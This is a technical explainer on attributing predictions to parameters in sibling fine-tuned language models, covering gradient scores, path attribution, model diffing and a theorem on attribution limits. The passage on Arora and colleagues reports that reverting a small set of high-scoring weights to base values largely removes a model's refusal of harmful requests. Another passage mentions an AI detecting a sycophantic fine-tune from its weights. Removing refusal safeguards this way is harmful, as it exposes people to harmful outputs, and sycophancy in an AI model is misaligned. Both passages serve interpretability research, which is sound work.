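# Comparing which parameters drive a prediction in two fine-tuned versions of one model

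## Two fine-tuned models, their shared base, and what is compared

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers of language models usually set these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm adjusts all of them until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the algorithm continues from the pretrained values with a smaller body of data that serves some purpose, such as mathematics or programming. A popular pretrained network has many fine-tuned descendants. Any two of them start from the same values, but they can answer a prompt differently, or give the same answer while relying on different weights. One way to find out which weights each relies on is to score the weights in both models and compare the scores. Few studies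 do this for two descendants directly, and most compare one descendant with its pretrained network.

The pretrained network is the *base model*, with weights $\theta_0$. Two models that start from it and go through separate fine-tuning are *sibling models*, A and B, with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. A model's *weight change* is whatever fine-tuning added, so $\theta_A - \theta_0$ for model A. (Work on merging models calls this a task vector.) The gap between siblings is the difference of their weight changes:

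$$\theta_A - \theta_B = (\theta_A - \theta_0) - (\theta_B - \theta_0)$$

Arithmetic of this kind needs a shared base, as *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) states. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on compact model storage, shows why. It compared weights position by position and found that three fine-tuned variants of Llama-3.1-8B differed only slightly from it, while models from the separately pretrained Mistral-7B family differed from it much more. So the weights at the same position in models A and B have a common history. This doesn't guarantee that they still do the same job, because some changes to the weights, known as weight symmetries, leave the network's function unchanged.

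He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained and published 40 models for *MergeBench*, their research on merging models. Two of these, both fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, serve as the example here. Model A was trained on two collections of maths problems, first by imitating worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Model B was trained on Magicoder, a set of programming problems. One of the maths prompts is about a zoo with 16 pandas living in couples, where a quarter of the couples have one baby each, so the answer is 2 babies. *MergeBench* did not score individual weights, so the discussion of the panda problem below is illustrative.

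### Weights, gradients and adapters

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. Multiplying one row $w$ of a matrix by the input vector $x$ gives one number, $w \cdot x$. Such numbers are called *activations*, and they change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head carries information from one token position to another. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises the standard account, in which a head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it writes. An MLP neuron works at one position at a time. It computes one number from the vector it receives, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output.

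The *gradient* of a number with respect to a weight is the rate at which the number changes when that weight changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Training uses gradients of the loss, a penalty for poor predictions, to choose each update. Many attribution methods compute the same derivatives on a trained network.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the pretrained matrices and trains two thin ones beside each. The literature calls them $B$ and $A$; to keep them apart from the models, write $U$ and $V$:

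$$y = W_0 x + U V x$$

If $W_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $U$ is $k \times r$ and $V$ is $r \times d$, with $r$ small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $r = 16$ gives 131,072 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In the usual recipe, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, $V$ starts at small random values and $U$ at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model, and one can merge the trained adapter into the network as $W_0 + UV$.

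"The parameters" of a LoRA model can therefore mean either the adapter entries or the entries of the merged matrix. Adapter entries are worse for comparing siblings because many pairs $U, V$ have the same product, and unless the two training runs share a starting $V$, an entry in one adapter has no natural counterpart in the other. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, scored adapter entries by their gradients and found that the highest-scoring entries depended on the random start, but the layers and types of matrix they came from did not. Entries of the merged matrices do correspond, since both siblings' matrices start from the same $W_0$.

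### What parameter attribution measures

*Parameter attribution* scores a parameter, or a group of parameters, by how much it contributes to a number the model computes. Other kinds of attribution explain the same number by scoring something else. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort methods by what receives the score, which can be features of the input, training examples, or internal components such as neurons and heads. They argue that all three kinds use largely the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation). For the panda problem, attribution to the input would score tokens such as "16" and "25%", and attribution to training data would score the maths problems that model A saw in fine-tuning.

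Attribution to components usually means attribution to their activations, and this is the kind most easily mistaken for parameter attribution. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, apply one method in both forms. For activations, they run one model on two inputs (16 pandas and then 24, say) and blend a component's activation on one input with its activation on the other. For parameters, they keep the prompt and blend two sets of weights:

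$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a *mask*, a number from 0 to 1 for each group of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A group's values come from $\theta_b$ when its $\alpha$ is 0 and from $\theta_s$ when it is 1. The activation version measures what a head's response to these particular pandas contributes, while the parameter version measures what the head's weights contribute compared with other weights it might have had. Arora and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama model and its base. The formula could presumably also be applied to two siblings, but they did not test this.

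### Four choices behind every score

A score for a weight means little until one has fixed the target quantity, the inputs, the unit and the reference point.

The *target quantity* is the number to explain. Suppose models A and B have both read the panda problem and the opening of a solution, and the next token should be the answer, "2". We could explain the loss on that token, or the difference between the scores a model gives to "2" and to "4", which is the result of taking a quarter of the pandas instead of a quarter of the couples. A weight that raises the scores of all digits equally may lower the loss by making a digit more likely than a word, but it doesn't change the difference. Explaining the loss therefore partly involves explaining why the model produces a number at all, while explaining the difference involves explaining why it counts couples.

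A comparison has to feed both models the same fixed *input*. If each generated its own text, model A might write out a calculation and model B a short program, and after the first differing token they would no longer have the same input. The comparison also has to settle how widely its result should hold, since the weights behind the panda answer may not be the ones behind a recursive Java function. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a measure of this for a real sibling pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It ranks output channels (a channel is the output of one matrix row) by how far the two models' activations differed. Of the top 1% for English maths, 67.6% were also in the top 1% for English science but only 25.3% were in the top 1% for Arabic maths, so language made more difference than subject.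 These are activation differences, not attribution scores, but attribution scores probably depend on the prompt too.

The *unit* is the group of weights that gets one score. It can be a single weight, a matrix row, a neuron, a head, a weight direction, or a layer. Arora and colleagues used rows, together with the vectors that rescale activations between layers. Larger units mean fewer scores to compute, but opposite effects inside a unit can cancel out. Larger units also make the two fine-tuned models look more alike. For example, models A and B might both depend heavily on layer 20 for the panda answer but use quite different neurons within it.

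The remaining choice is the *reference point*, the weights against which a contribution is measured. For example, a weight might be 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 in model A and 0.9 in model B, and multiply an input of 5 that feeds straight into the target quantity. In model A, it contributes 6.0 measured against zero, 1.0 against the base model and 1.5 against model B. All three figures are correct. The 6.0 includes the effect of pretraining, the 1.0 covers only what maths training added, and the 1.5 is this weight's contribution to the difference between the two models. A weight that fine-tuning did not change contributes exactly zero measured against the base model, however much the network depends on it.

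### Three questions that sound alike

"Which weights are different?" can stand for at least three questions, and they have different answers.

Subtracting the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights shows which ones changed, without running a prompt. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026) compares the weight changes of models fine-tuned from one base, using the cosine similarity between the changes and the overlap of their leading directions in each layer. Kundu gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of paired Gemma 3 270M fine-tunes, one honest and one sycophantic. It identified the sycophantic one in all six runs, though this does not show which weights drive a particular prediction.

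Identifying which weights matter to a prediction requires only one model, along with a prompt and a target quantity. Comparing two models fine-tuned from the same base means doing this analysis once for each.

*Which weight changes caused the two models to differ?* Now the thing to explain is the gap $f(\theta_A) - f(\theta_B)$, where $f$ is the target quantity on a fixed input. Subtracting model B's scores from model A's does not in general answer it. A network with three weights is enough to show this. Let

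$$f = w_2\,(w_1 x_1 + w_3 x_2)$$

and take a prompt on which $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Model A's output is then 6 and model B's is 0.2.

| Weight | Base | A | B | Drop in A's output if set to zero | Drop in B's output if set to zero | Drop in A's output if given B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| $w_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $w_3$ | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

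The weight that changed most, $w_3$, has no effect on this prompt because it multiplies zero, though it would dominate model B's output on a prompt with $x_2 = 1$. Fine-tuning left $w_2$ unchanged but made its input larger, so $w_2$ matters thirty times as much in model A as in model B. Because $w_2$ has the same value in both models, it accounts for none of the gap, which comes entirely from $w_1$.

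Real networks show something similar. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning changes relatively few weights by much and leaves most close to their pretrained values. Experiments by Sehanobish and Lovering suggest that the weights that change most may not be the most important. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and let only 10,000 adapter entries change. Accuracy rose from 9.5% to 9.8% when the entries were picked at random and to 64.2% when they were picked by their gradients, slightly above the 62.8% of a full adapter. Yet in their runs on a second maths benchmark, random entries moved by broadly similar amounts overall to gradient-picked ones, while the model's predictions hardly changed. This contrast was specific to reinforcement learning, as random entries did nearly as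 well as chosen ones under supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

In the 64.2% model, each trained entry changes one row of a merged matrix, so at most 10,000 rows differ from the base model and every other row keeps its pretrained values. The new correct answers must therefore depend largely on those frozen rows. This is an inference from the design, which compares a base model with one descendant and does not score the frozen rows.

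The nearest evidence for siblings again comes from Jin and colleagues, who compared the 1% of channels whose weights differed most between the two Qwen models with the 1% whose activations differed most. The two sets overlapped by 3.8% to 5.6%, depending on the language and subject of the prompts, compared with 1% expected by chance. Jin and colleagues suggest that activations can reveal channels that matter to an ability but that fine-tuning has not trained well. Another, simpler explanation is that $w \cdot x$ can differ because $w$ differs or because $x$ does, and $x$ carries the effects of every earlier layer. Neither ranking shows that a channel affects the answer.

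The effect of a weight change depends on which other changes are present, which complicates causal questions in particular. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) raises this problem for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If removing some weight changes from a fine-tuned model barely lowers its accuracy, the remaining changes may be supporting the same predictions. The removed changes might still recover much of the improvement if they were the only ones kept.

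### Model diffing

The Alignment Forum's *Model Diffing* page defines *model diffing* as the study of mechanistic changes that fine-tuning introduces. The name comes from software, where programmers review a new version by its differences from the last. Most of this work compares activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) average a model's activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, before and after fine-tuning, and subtract one average from the other. An AI agent with access to the result identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only prompt the models. Another method trains a *crosscoder* on both models at once. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a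 learned list. Each feature has one output vector per model. If the two vectors are of similar length, the models share the feature; if one is close to zero, only the other model has it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is a variant for narrow fine-tuning, while *Diff Mining* (2026) compares output scores instead of internal activations. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues isolated features that matched the expected differences in behaviour between models, but they leave open whether such features reflect differences in how the models compute or only in how they represent things.

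## Contribution scores computed from gradients

The direct way to measure a weight's contribution is to change it and run the model again. For a model with 8 billion weights, this takes 8 billion runs per prompt. Gradients take far less compute, because one forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative of the target quantity with respect to every weight. But a derivative describes the effect of only very small changes, and the weights of the two fine-tuned models may differ by more than that.

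### Four scores and their reference points

The table gives four scores for weight $i$ in model A, where $f(\theta)$ is the target quantity on a fixed input. The first three rows use gradients at $\theta_A$.

| Score | Formula | Reference point | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | $\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$ | None | How strongly $f$ reacts to a small change in the weight |
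| Gradient times weight | $\theta_{A,i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}$ | Zero | The drop in $f$ if the weight became zero |
| Gradient times weight change | $(\theta_{A,i}-\theta_{0,i})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}$ | Base model | The drop in $f$ if the weight went back to its base value |
| Path attribution | $(\theta_{A,i}-\theta_{0,i})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}\big(\theta_0+\alpha(\theta_A-\theta_0)\big)\,d\alpha$ | Base model | The weight's share of $f(\theta_A)-f(\theta_0)$ |

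The squared gradient is closely related to Fisher information. Take the log-probability of the next token as the target quantity, and average its squared gradient over many inputs $x$ and over tokens $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. The result is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

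If weight $i$ moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the model's predictions shift by about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_{ii}\,\varepsilon^2$, where $F_{ii}$ is the weight's Fisher information and the shift is measured as KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Many implementations take $y$ from a dataset instead of sampling it from the model, which gives the empirical Fisher, a different quantity that is easier to compute. Either way, the score has no sign. A large value in model A means that the panda answer is sensitive to this weight, but it doesn't show whether the weight helps or whether maths training changed it.

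Gradient times weight and gradient times weight change are the same estimate with different reference points. If $r$ is any other value that the weight might have had, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$f(\theta_A) - f(\theta_A \text{ with } \theta_i = r) \;\approx\; (\theta_{A,i} - r)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Setting $r$ to zero, to the base model's value or to model B's value gives three different scores from one gradient. The earlier contributions of 6.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for a single weight all came from one gradient of 5 in this way, and they were exact because $f$ was linear in that weight. In a deep network, $f$ usually isn't linear in a weight, and the estimate gets worse as $r$ moves away from the weight's current value.

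Path attribution deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole line between two sets of weights. The method comes from *integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to score the pixels of an image. They kept the network fixed and changed the input gradually from a blank image to the real one, whereas path attribution keeps the input fixed and changes the weights.

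### Why path scores add up

Let $\delta = \theta_A - \theta_0$ be model A's weight change, and let $\gamma(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\delta$. This is the earlier blend of two sets of weights, with the same $\alpha$ for every weight. Along this line from the base model to model A, $f$ depends on only one number, $\alpha$, and the chain rule gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}(\gamma(\alpha))$$

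Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into the total change in $f$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

$$f(\theta_A) - f(\theta_0) = \sum_i \delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha$$

Each term on the right is one weight's path score, so the scores sum exactly to the change in the target quantity, a property called *completeness*. Suppose the gap between the scores for "2" and "4" on the panda problem is 1.0 in the base model and 5.0 in model A. The path scores of all the weights then sum to 4.0, and summing them within each layer splits that 4.0 among the layers.

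The derivation works for any smooth path between the two sets of weights, not just a straight line. Every such path gives scores with the same total, but the scores of individual parameters may differ between paths.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $N$ points on the line, which takes one forward and one backward pass per point. With $N = 1$ and the point at model A, the result is the gradient times the weight change. Completeness also lets us check accuracy, since the computed scores should sum to the measured change in $f$. If they don't, $N$ is too small.

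### A network with two weights

In a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, an input fixed at 1 gives the output $f = w_1 w_2$. The base model has parameters $\theta_0 = (1, 1)$. Fine-tuning raises $w_1$ in model A and $w_2$ in model B, giving $\theta_A = (2, 1)$ and $\theta_B = (1, 2)$. Both fine-tuned models double any input, so their outputs always agree, and for the fixed input the output rises from 1 to 2 in both.

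The gradient of $f$ is $(w_2, w_1)$, so it is $(1, 2)$ in model A and $(2, 1)$ in model B.

| Score for $(w_1, w_2)$ | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (+3, −3) |
| Gradient times weight | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times weight change | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, +1) |
| Path attribution from the base model | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, +1) |
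| Path attribution directly from A to B | | | (−1.5, +1.5) |

By gradient times weight, the siblings are identical. Setting either weight to zero removes the whole output of 2, so each weight scores 2 in each model. (The scores sum to 4, twice the output, because both weights get full credit for the same product.)

Path attribution from the base model gives different scores. Only $w_1$ changes between the base model and model A, and its gradient is 1 along the whole path, so the scores are $(1, 0)$. Only $w_2$ changes between the base model and model B, so the scores are $(0, 1)$. Each pair sums to 1, which is the increase in the output.

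For the direct path, the weights are $(2-\alpha,\, 1+\alpha)$, with $w_1$ falling by 1 and $w_2$ rising by 1:

$$w_1:\; -\int_0^1 (1+\alpha)\,d\alpha = -1.5 \qquad\qquad w_2:\; +\int_0^1 (2-\alpha)\,d\alpha = +1.5$$

These sum to zero, as they must when $f(\theta_B) = f(\theta_A)$. Averaging over 100 points that include model B's end of the line but not model A's would instead give −1.505 and +1.495, which sum to −0.01. The check described above would reveal this error.

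So two models that compute the same function can have equal scores, scores that differ by 1, or scores that differ by 1.5, depending on the scoring method. The methods disagree because the scores depend on the weights, and many sets of weights can compute the same function. Halving $w_1$ and doubling $w_2$ turns model A into model B without changing the function, a weight symmetry. Gradient times weight stays the same because the gradient of $w_1$ doubles when $w_1$ halves. Scores measured from the base model change because the base model's weights stay fixed. The equal scores better describe how the network produces its output now, but the right answer to where fine-tuning put the improvement is $w_1$ in one model and $w_2$ in the other.

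The gap between 1 and 1.5 has a different cause, the choice of route between the models. Subtracting model A's base-path scores from model B's gives the scores for a route that runs from A back to the base model and then on to B. That route turns at $(1, 1)$, while the straight line from A to B passes through $(1.5, 1.5)$, where both weights are larger and so each has a stronger effect on the product. A route through $(2, 2)$ would give $(-2, +2)$. All three sets of scores are complete, and there is no purely mathematical reason to prefer one.

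For two real fine-tuned models, the path through the base model compares what each fine-tuning run added, while the straight path between them decomposes the change from one finished model to the other. Both can be useful, but anyone publishing a comparison has to state which path they used, because the choice could change even the ranking of the weights.

### A path between a network and its fine-tuned version

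*Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of path attribution in weight space. It studies networks that enlarge low-resolution photographs without being told whether the picture is blurry, noisy or neither, and examines whether a single network contains separate parts for removing blur and removing noise. Its method, FAIG (Filter Attribution Integrated Gradients), scores each filter, a small square grid of weights in a convolutional layer.

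The choice of reference point gets more attention in their paper than in most later work. They ask three things of the baseline model:

- It should lack the function under study, so it must be unable to remove blur or noise.
- It should still output an image with the same content as its input. Otherwise the scores would include changes that have nothing to do with blur or noise.
- Its weights should be close to those of the target model, so that nothing changes drastically along the path and only a few filters stand out.

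Fine-tuning is a convenient way to get such a pair. Xie and colleagues first trained a network to enlarge clean images, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of clean, blurry and noisy ones. Their target quantity was the squared distance between the network's output and the true image, and they approximated the integral with 100 steps.

A score computed this way for blurry images will also pick up filters that help with noise. FAIG therefore averages each parameter's absolute score over a dataset of blurry images and subtracts the same average for noisy images. The difference should reflect what is specific to deblurring. When Xie and colleagues skipped the subtraction and disabled the top 1% of deblurring filters, the network also lost its ability to remove noise.

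Because of the absolute values, the scores no longer sum to the change in the loss. The absolute values also hide a sign error in the published formulas, which switch sign between the general path and the straight line. The error doesn't affect a ranking by size, but anyone computing signed scores for sibling models would need to fix the direction first.

To test the scores, Xie and colleagues replaced the chosen filters with the baseline model's filters at the same positions and measured how much the output changed. The figures below are mean squared differences between the edges in the two output images, multiplied by 1,000. A larger number means the filters mattered more.

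| How the filters were chosen | Blurry images, 1% replaced | Noisy images, 1% replaced | Blurry images, 5% replaced | Noisy images, 5% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIG | 6.68 | 6.62 | 7.53 | 16.28 |
| Integrated gradients along a path between inputs | 4.31 | 4.22 | 6.41 | 8.01 |
| Largest weight change | 0.18 | 0.49 | 2.16 | 3.25 |
| Random | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The filters that fine-tuning had changed most were poor candidates. For blurry images, replacing the 1% that changed most altered the output about 37 times less than replacing FAIG's choice. The method in the second row is a more demanding control. It also uses gradients with respect to filters, but collects them while the input changes from a blank image to the real one. It did much better than chance but worse than FAIG. This is expected, because the test exchanges two sets of weights and only FAIG's path runs between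 them.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the positions of the filters matter apart from their values. Starting again from the baseline model, they retrained only 1% of the filters and measured image quality as PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher means closer to the true image). On blurry images, retraining FAIG's deblurring filters gave 28.05 dB, compared with 27.03 dB for random filters, 26.76 dB for those with the largest weight changes, and 29.20 dB for retraining everything. On noisy images, FAIG's denoising filters had a much smaller advantage over random ones, at 25.79 dB compared with 25.53 dB. The evidence that position matters is therefore fairly good for deblurring and weak for denoising.

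FAIG scores also varied with the input. Xie and colleagues compared the top filters for a single image with the top filters for each kind of damage. They could then tell with 98% accuracy whether the image was noisy and with 96% accuracy whether it was blurry. This supports the earlier guess that attribution scores depend on the prompt.

These findings may not fully carry over to the two Llama siblings, because Xie and colleagues compared a base network with only one descendant, used one strength of blur and one of noise, and tested only convolutional networks without attention. Their requirements are still a useful checklist. Llama-3.1-8B is a reasonable baseline for the maths model, though it can presumably do some arithmetic already and so doesn't entirely lack the function. The programming model is a more doubtful baseline, because if programming data also improved its arithmetic, a direct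 path between the siblings would give little credit to an ability that both had gained.

### From image filters to language models

*Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses parameter-space integrated gradients to teach one network a series of image-restoration tasks without losing the earlier ones. For each new task, the method briefly fine-tunes the whole network, scores its filters with a 50-step path, and selects the highest-scoring filters, plus a few that resemble them least, for further training. It resets all other weights to their previous values.

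Unlike Xie and colleagues, Feng and colleagues use as their baseline a network fine-tuned to reproduce its input unchanged, damage included. According to their published algorithm, this copying network and the network fine-tuned for the second task both start from the model for the first task. For the second task, the path therefore runs between two separately fine-tuned descendants of one network. Feng and colleagues don't describe this as a comparison of siblings, and one of the two networks serves only as a reference point, but it is the closest published case to a direct sibling path among the studies here.

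The selection was checked by resetting filters to their values in the copying network. The table gives PSNR in decibels for three tasks, including dehazing, the second in the series.

| Filters reset | Dehazing | Removing snow | Brightening dark images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.52 | 27.85 | 20.23 |
| 0.1%, from the selected filters | 23.15 | 26.34 | 19.29 |
| 0.1%, random | 26.95 | 27.75 | 20.76 |
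| 1%, from the selected filters | 16.10 | 20.19 | 13.16 |
| 1%, random | 18.79 | 23.73 | 18.01 |
| 1.5%, from the selected filters | 15.85 | 20.42 | 11.62 |
| 1.5%, random | 18.11 | 20.67 | 16.89 |
| Damaged input, no restoration | 15.55 | 18.94 | 9.72 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a small set of filters carries each ability, and the figures for 0.1% support them, especially for dehazing. At 1%, however, random filters also do a lot of damage. On dehazing, they cause about three quarters as much loss as the selected filters, and on snow the two losses are almost equal at 1.5%. In the experiment of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, replacing random filters barely mattered. One possible reason is that the copying network has itself been fine-tuned, so even a filter irrelevant to haze may no longer fit the filters around it. If so, the same could happen whenever one sibling serves as the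 reference for another, and a random control would be essential.

The selected filters also overlapped heavily between tasks. By the fourth task, 54.1% of the selected filters had already been selected for an earlier one, and by the tenth, 88.3% had, although the last five tasks were all denoising at different strengths. Feng and colleagues say that their results don't show that different tasks use separate filters. Two fine-tuned versions with similar lists of important units might therefore have learned quite different things.

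*IGU-LoRA* (2026) has since extended integrated gradients to scoring parameters during the fine-tuning of large language models, on the grounds that gradients at a single point tend to vanish in deep networks. Arora and colleagues tested a similar method, Expected Gradients, on the weight changes between Llama models and their instruction-tuned versions. This method takes gradients at random points on the line instead of at regular intervals, which gives the same average in expectation.

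They targeted refusal of harmful requests. When they restored the highest-scoring 2% of weights in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to their base values, the model's score on a test of compliance with such requests rose from 4.3 to 67.3, but its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 29.5% to 10.5%. In the 8B model, restoring 1% raised compliance from 2.6 to 59.5. Maths accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 76.5%, but the score for following instructions dropped from 74.7% to 47.5%. So the scores found weights that refusal depends on, along with many that other abilities depend on. The lack of anything like FAIG's subtraction step to protect those abilities may explain some of this damage, but not all of it, because a learned mask trained on the same objective, also without protection, preserved them much better.

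### Where gradients mislead

*Saturation* occurs when a quantity no longer changes with a weight that produced it. Let $f = \min(w, 1)$, with $w = 0$ in the base model and $w = 3$ in model A. At $w = 3$ the gradient is zero, so the squared gradient, gradient times weight and gradient times weight change are all zero, even though the weight produces the entire output. Path attribution correctly gives 1, because the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and zero after that, and the weight change is 3.

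This matters when comparing the two models because one may be much more confident than the other. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to that token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is its probability. If model A gives "2" a probability of 0.99 and model B gives it 0.5, this factor is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B. Model A's gradients may then be far smaller throughout, and someone comparing raw contribution scores could conclude that model A relies less on its weights for the answer it predicts more confidently. Taking gradients of the difference between the token scores for "2" and "4", instead of the log-probability, removes this factor, although saturation can still occur inside the network.

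*Cancellation* hides contributions of opposite sign. A weight with a gradient of +3 on one maths problem and −3 on another has an average gradient of zero, but its average squared gradient is 9. Squaring after averaging would give zero. Cancellation can also happen along a path. If $f = w(2 - w)$ and $w$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises to 1 and returns to 0, so the path score is zero. This score correctly measures the total change but doesn't show how strongly $f$ depends on the weight. Gradient times weight change is less accurate here, because taking the gradient at $w = 2$ gives a score of −4 even though the output has no net change.

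*Interaction* means that the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of another. In the two-weight network, giving model A only model B's $w_1$ lowers the output from 2 to 1, while giving it only model B's $w_2$ raises the output to 4. These separate effects, −1 and +2, sum to 1, but the full change from A to B is 0. The remaining −1 is the interaction effect, which appears only when both weights change. The straight path splits it equally between the weights, changing their contributions from −1 to −1.5 and from +2 to +1.5.

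Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, proved a bound on this discrepancy. They were scoring input features, but the proof concerns any twice continuously differentiable function $g$ of variables between 0 and 1, so a mask over weight changes qualifies as well. Let $g(s)$ be the target quantity when a fraction $s_i$ of weight $i$'s change is present, and let $H_{ij}$ be the second derivative of $g$ with respect to $s_i$ and $s_j$. Then

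$$\left|\,\text{path score of } i - \text{effect of switching } i \text{ alone}\,\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{s,\,i}\left|\sum_{j\ne i} H_{ij}(s)\right|$$

For the step from A to B, $g = (2 - s_1)(1 + s_2)$ and $H_{12} = -1$, so the bound is 0.5. The actual discrepancy is also 0.5 for both weights, so the bound can be tight. If no weights interact, the bound is zero and path scores equal the effects of single switches. In a network with billions of weights, the sum has billions of terms and the bound may well be too loose to be useful.

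Redundancy is a common form of interaction. Axiotis and colleagues show that when several variables are interchangeable and only the largest of them affects the output, path attribution from zero gives them all the same score. A list of the top ten units could then be ten copies of one mechanism. To avoid this, they select the units with the highest scores, switch them fully on, recompute the scores of the rest, and repeat. The copies then score zero because they add nothing to the effect of the selected unit. They tested this method on images, graphs and tabular data, but not on weights.

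The last difficulty is the *choice of path*, which can cause more trouble in weight space than the two-weight example suggests. Every point on the line between the two models is a network that nobody trained. A network midway between a maths model and a programming model might do neither task well, yet its gradients would count towards the scores as much as those of the two models themselves. Plotting the target quantity $f$ along the path is a simple check. The scores are easier to trust if $f$ changes smoothly from one end to the other than if it collapses in the middle and recovers.

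### The impossibility theorem

Path attribution avoids the saturation problem and its scores add up exactly, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties do not guarantee useful information. Their theorem concerns methods that score the features of an input, and it has two kinds of condition.

The method must be complete and linear. It is complete if the scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline (or its average output over the baselines, if there are several). It is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of each model's scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these requirements.

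The class of models must also be varied enough that, for any model in it, it contains others that behave the same near the input but differently further away, where the baseline is. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Now suppose someone wants to use the scores to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near the input, such as whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. Call the rate at which a decision rule correctly detects the first behaviour its sensitivity, and the rate at which it correctly recognises the second its specificity. Under these conditions, the theorem states that in the worst case

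$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves as much. No cleverer reading of the scores helps, because the limit applies to every rule based on them.

One weight is enough to see why. Let $w$ go from 0 in the base model to 1 in model A, and compare two target quantities:

$$f_1(w) = w \qquad\qquad f_2(w) = 3w - 2w^2$$

Both functions start at 0 and end at 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 in each case. At $w = 1$, however, the slope of $f_1$ is +1 and the slope of $f_2$ is −1. A slight increase in the weight would raise $f_1$ and lower $f_2$, even though their scores are identical. The plain gradient distinguishes them because it isn't complete and describes only how each function behaves near model A.

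Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to scores over weights, because it is about inputs. Path attribution in weight space is also complete and linear, but the other condition is harder to transfer. The theorem allows the model to vary freely, whereas a given architecture and prompt fix $f$ as a function of the weights. Showing that real networks can realise enough different functions of their weights would take a separate proof. Still, the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$ shows that the same kind of failure is possible in principle.

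The failure also affects the most important question for siblings, which is what would happen if one weight went back to its base value. Suppose two weights both go from 0 in the base model to 1 in model A. If $f = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)$, each has a path score of 0.5, and reverting one lowers the output by 0.5. If instead $f = \min(w_1 + w_2,\, 1)$, each again has a path score of 0.5, but reverting one changes nothing, because the other alone keeps the output at 1. The scores therefore don't determine the effect of reverting a weight, and subtracting one sibling's scores from the other's doesn't supply that information.

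However, the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that complete and linear scores can be uninformative, but not how often they are for networks trained in the ordinary way. The filters that FAIG selected had far larger effects than random ones, so its scores were clearly informative in that setting. The theorem also isn't a reason to prefer the other three scores in general. It doesn't cover the squared gradient, which isn't linear, or gradient times weight, which isn't complete, but both fail under saturation.

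Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then addressing it directly by evaluating the model repeatedly. For weights, that means using gradient scores to narrow billions of candidates to a short list, then swapping those weights between the two versions to see what the model does.

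## Matching the parameters of the two models

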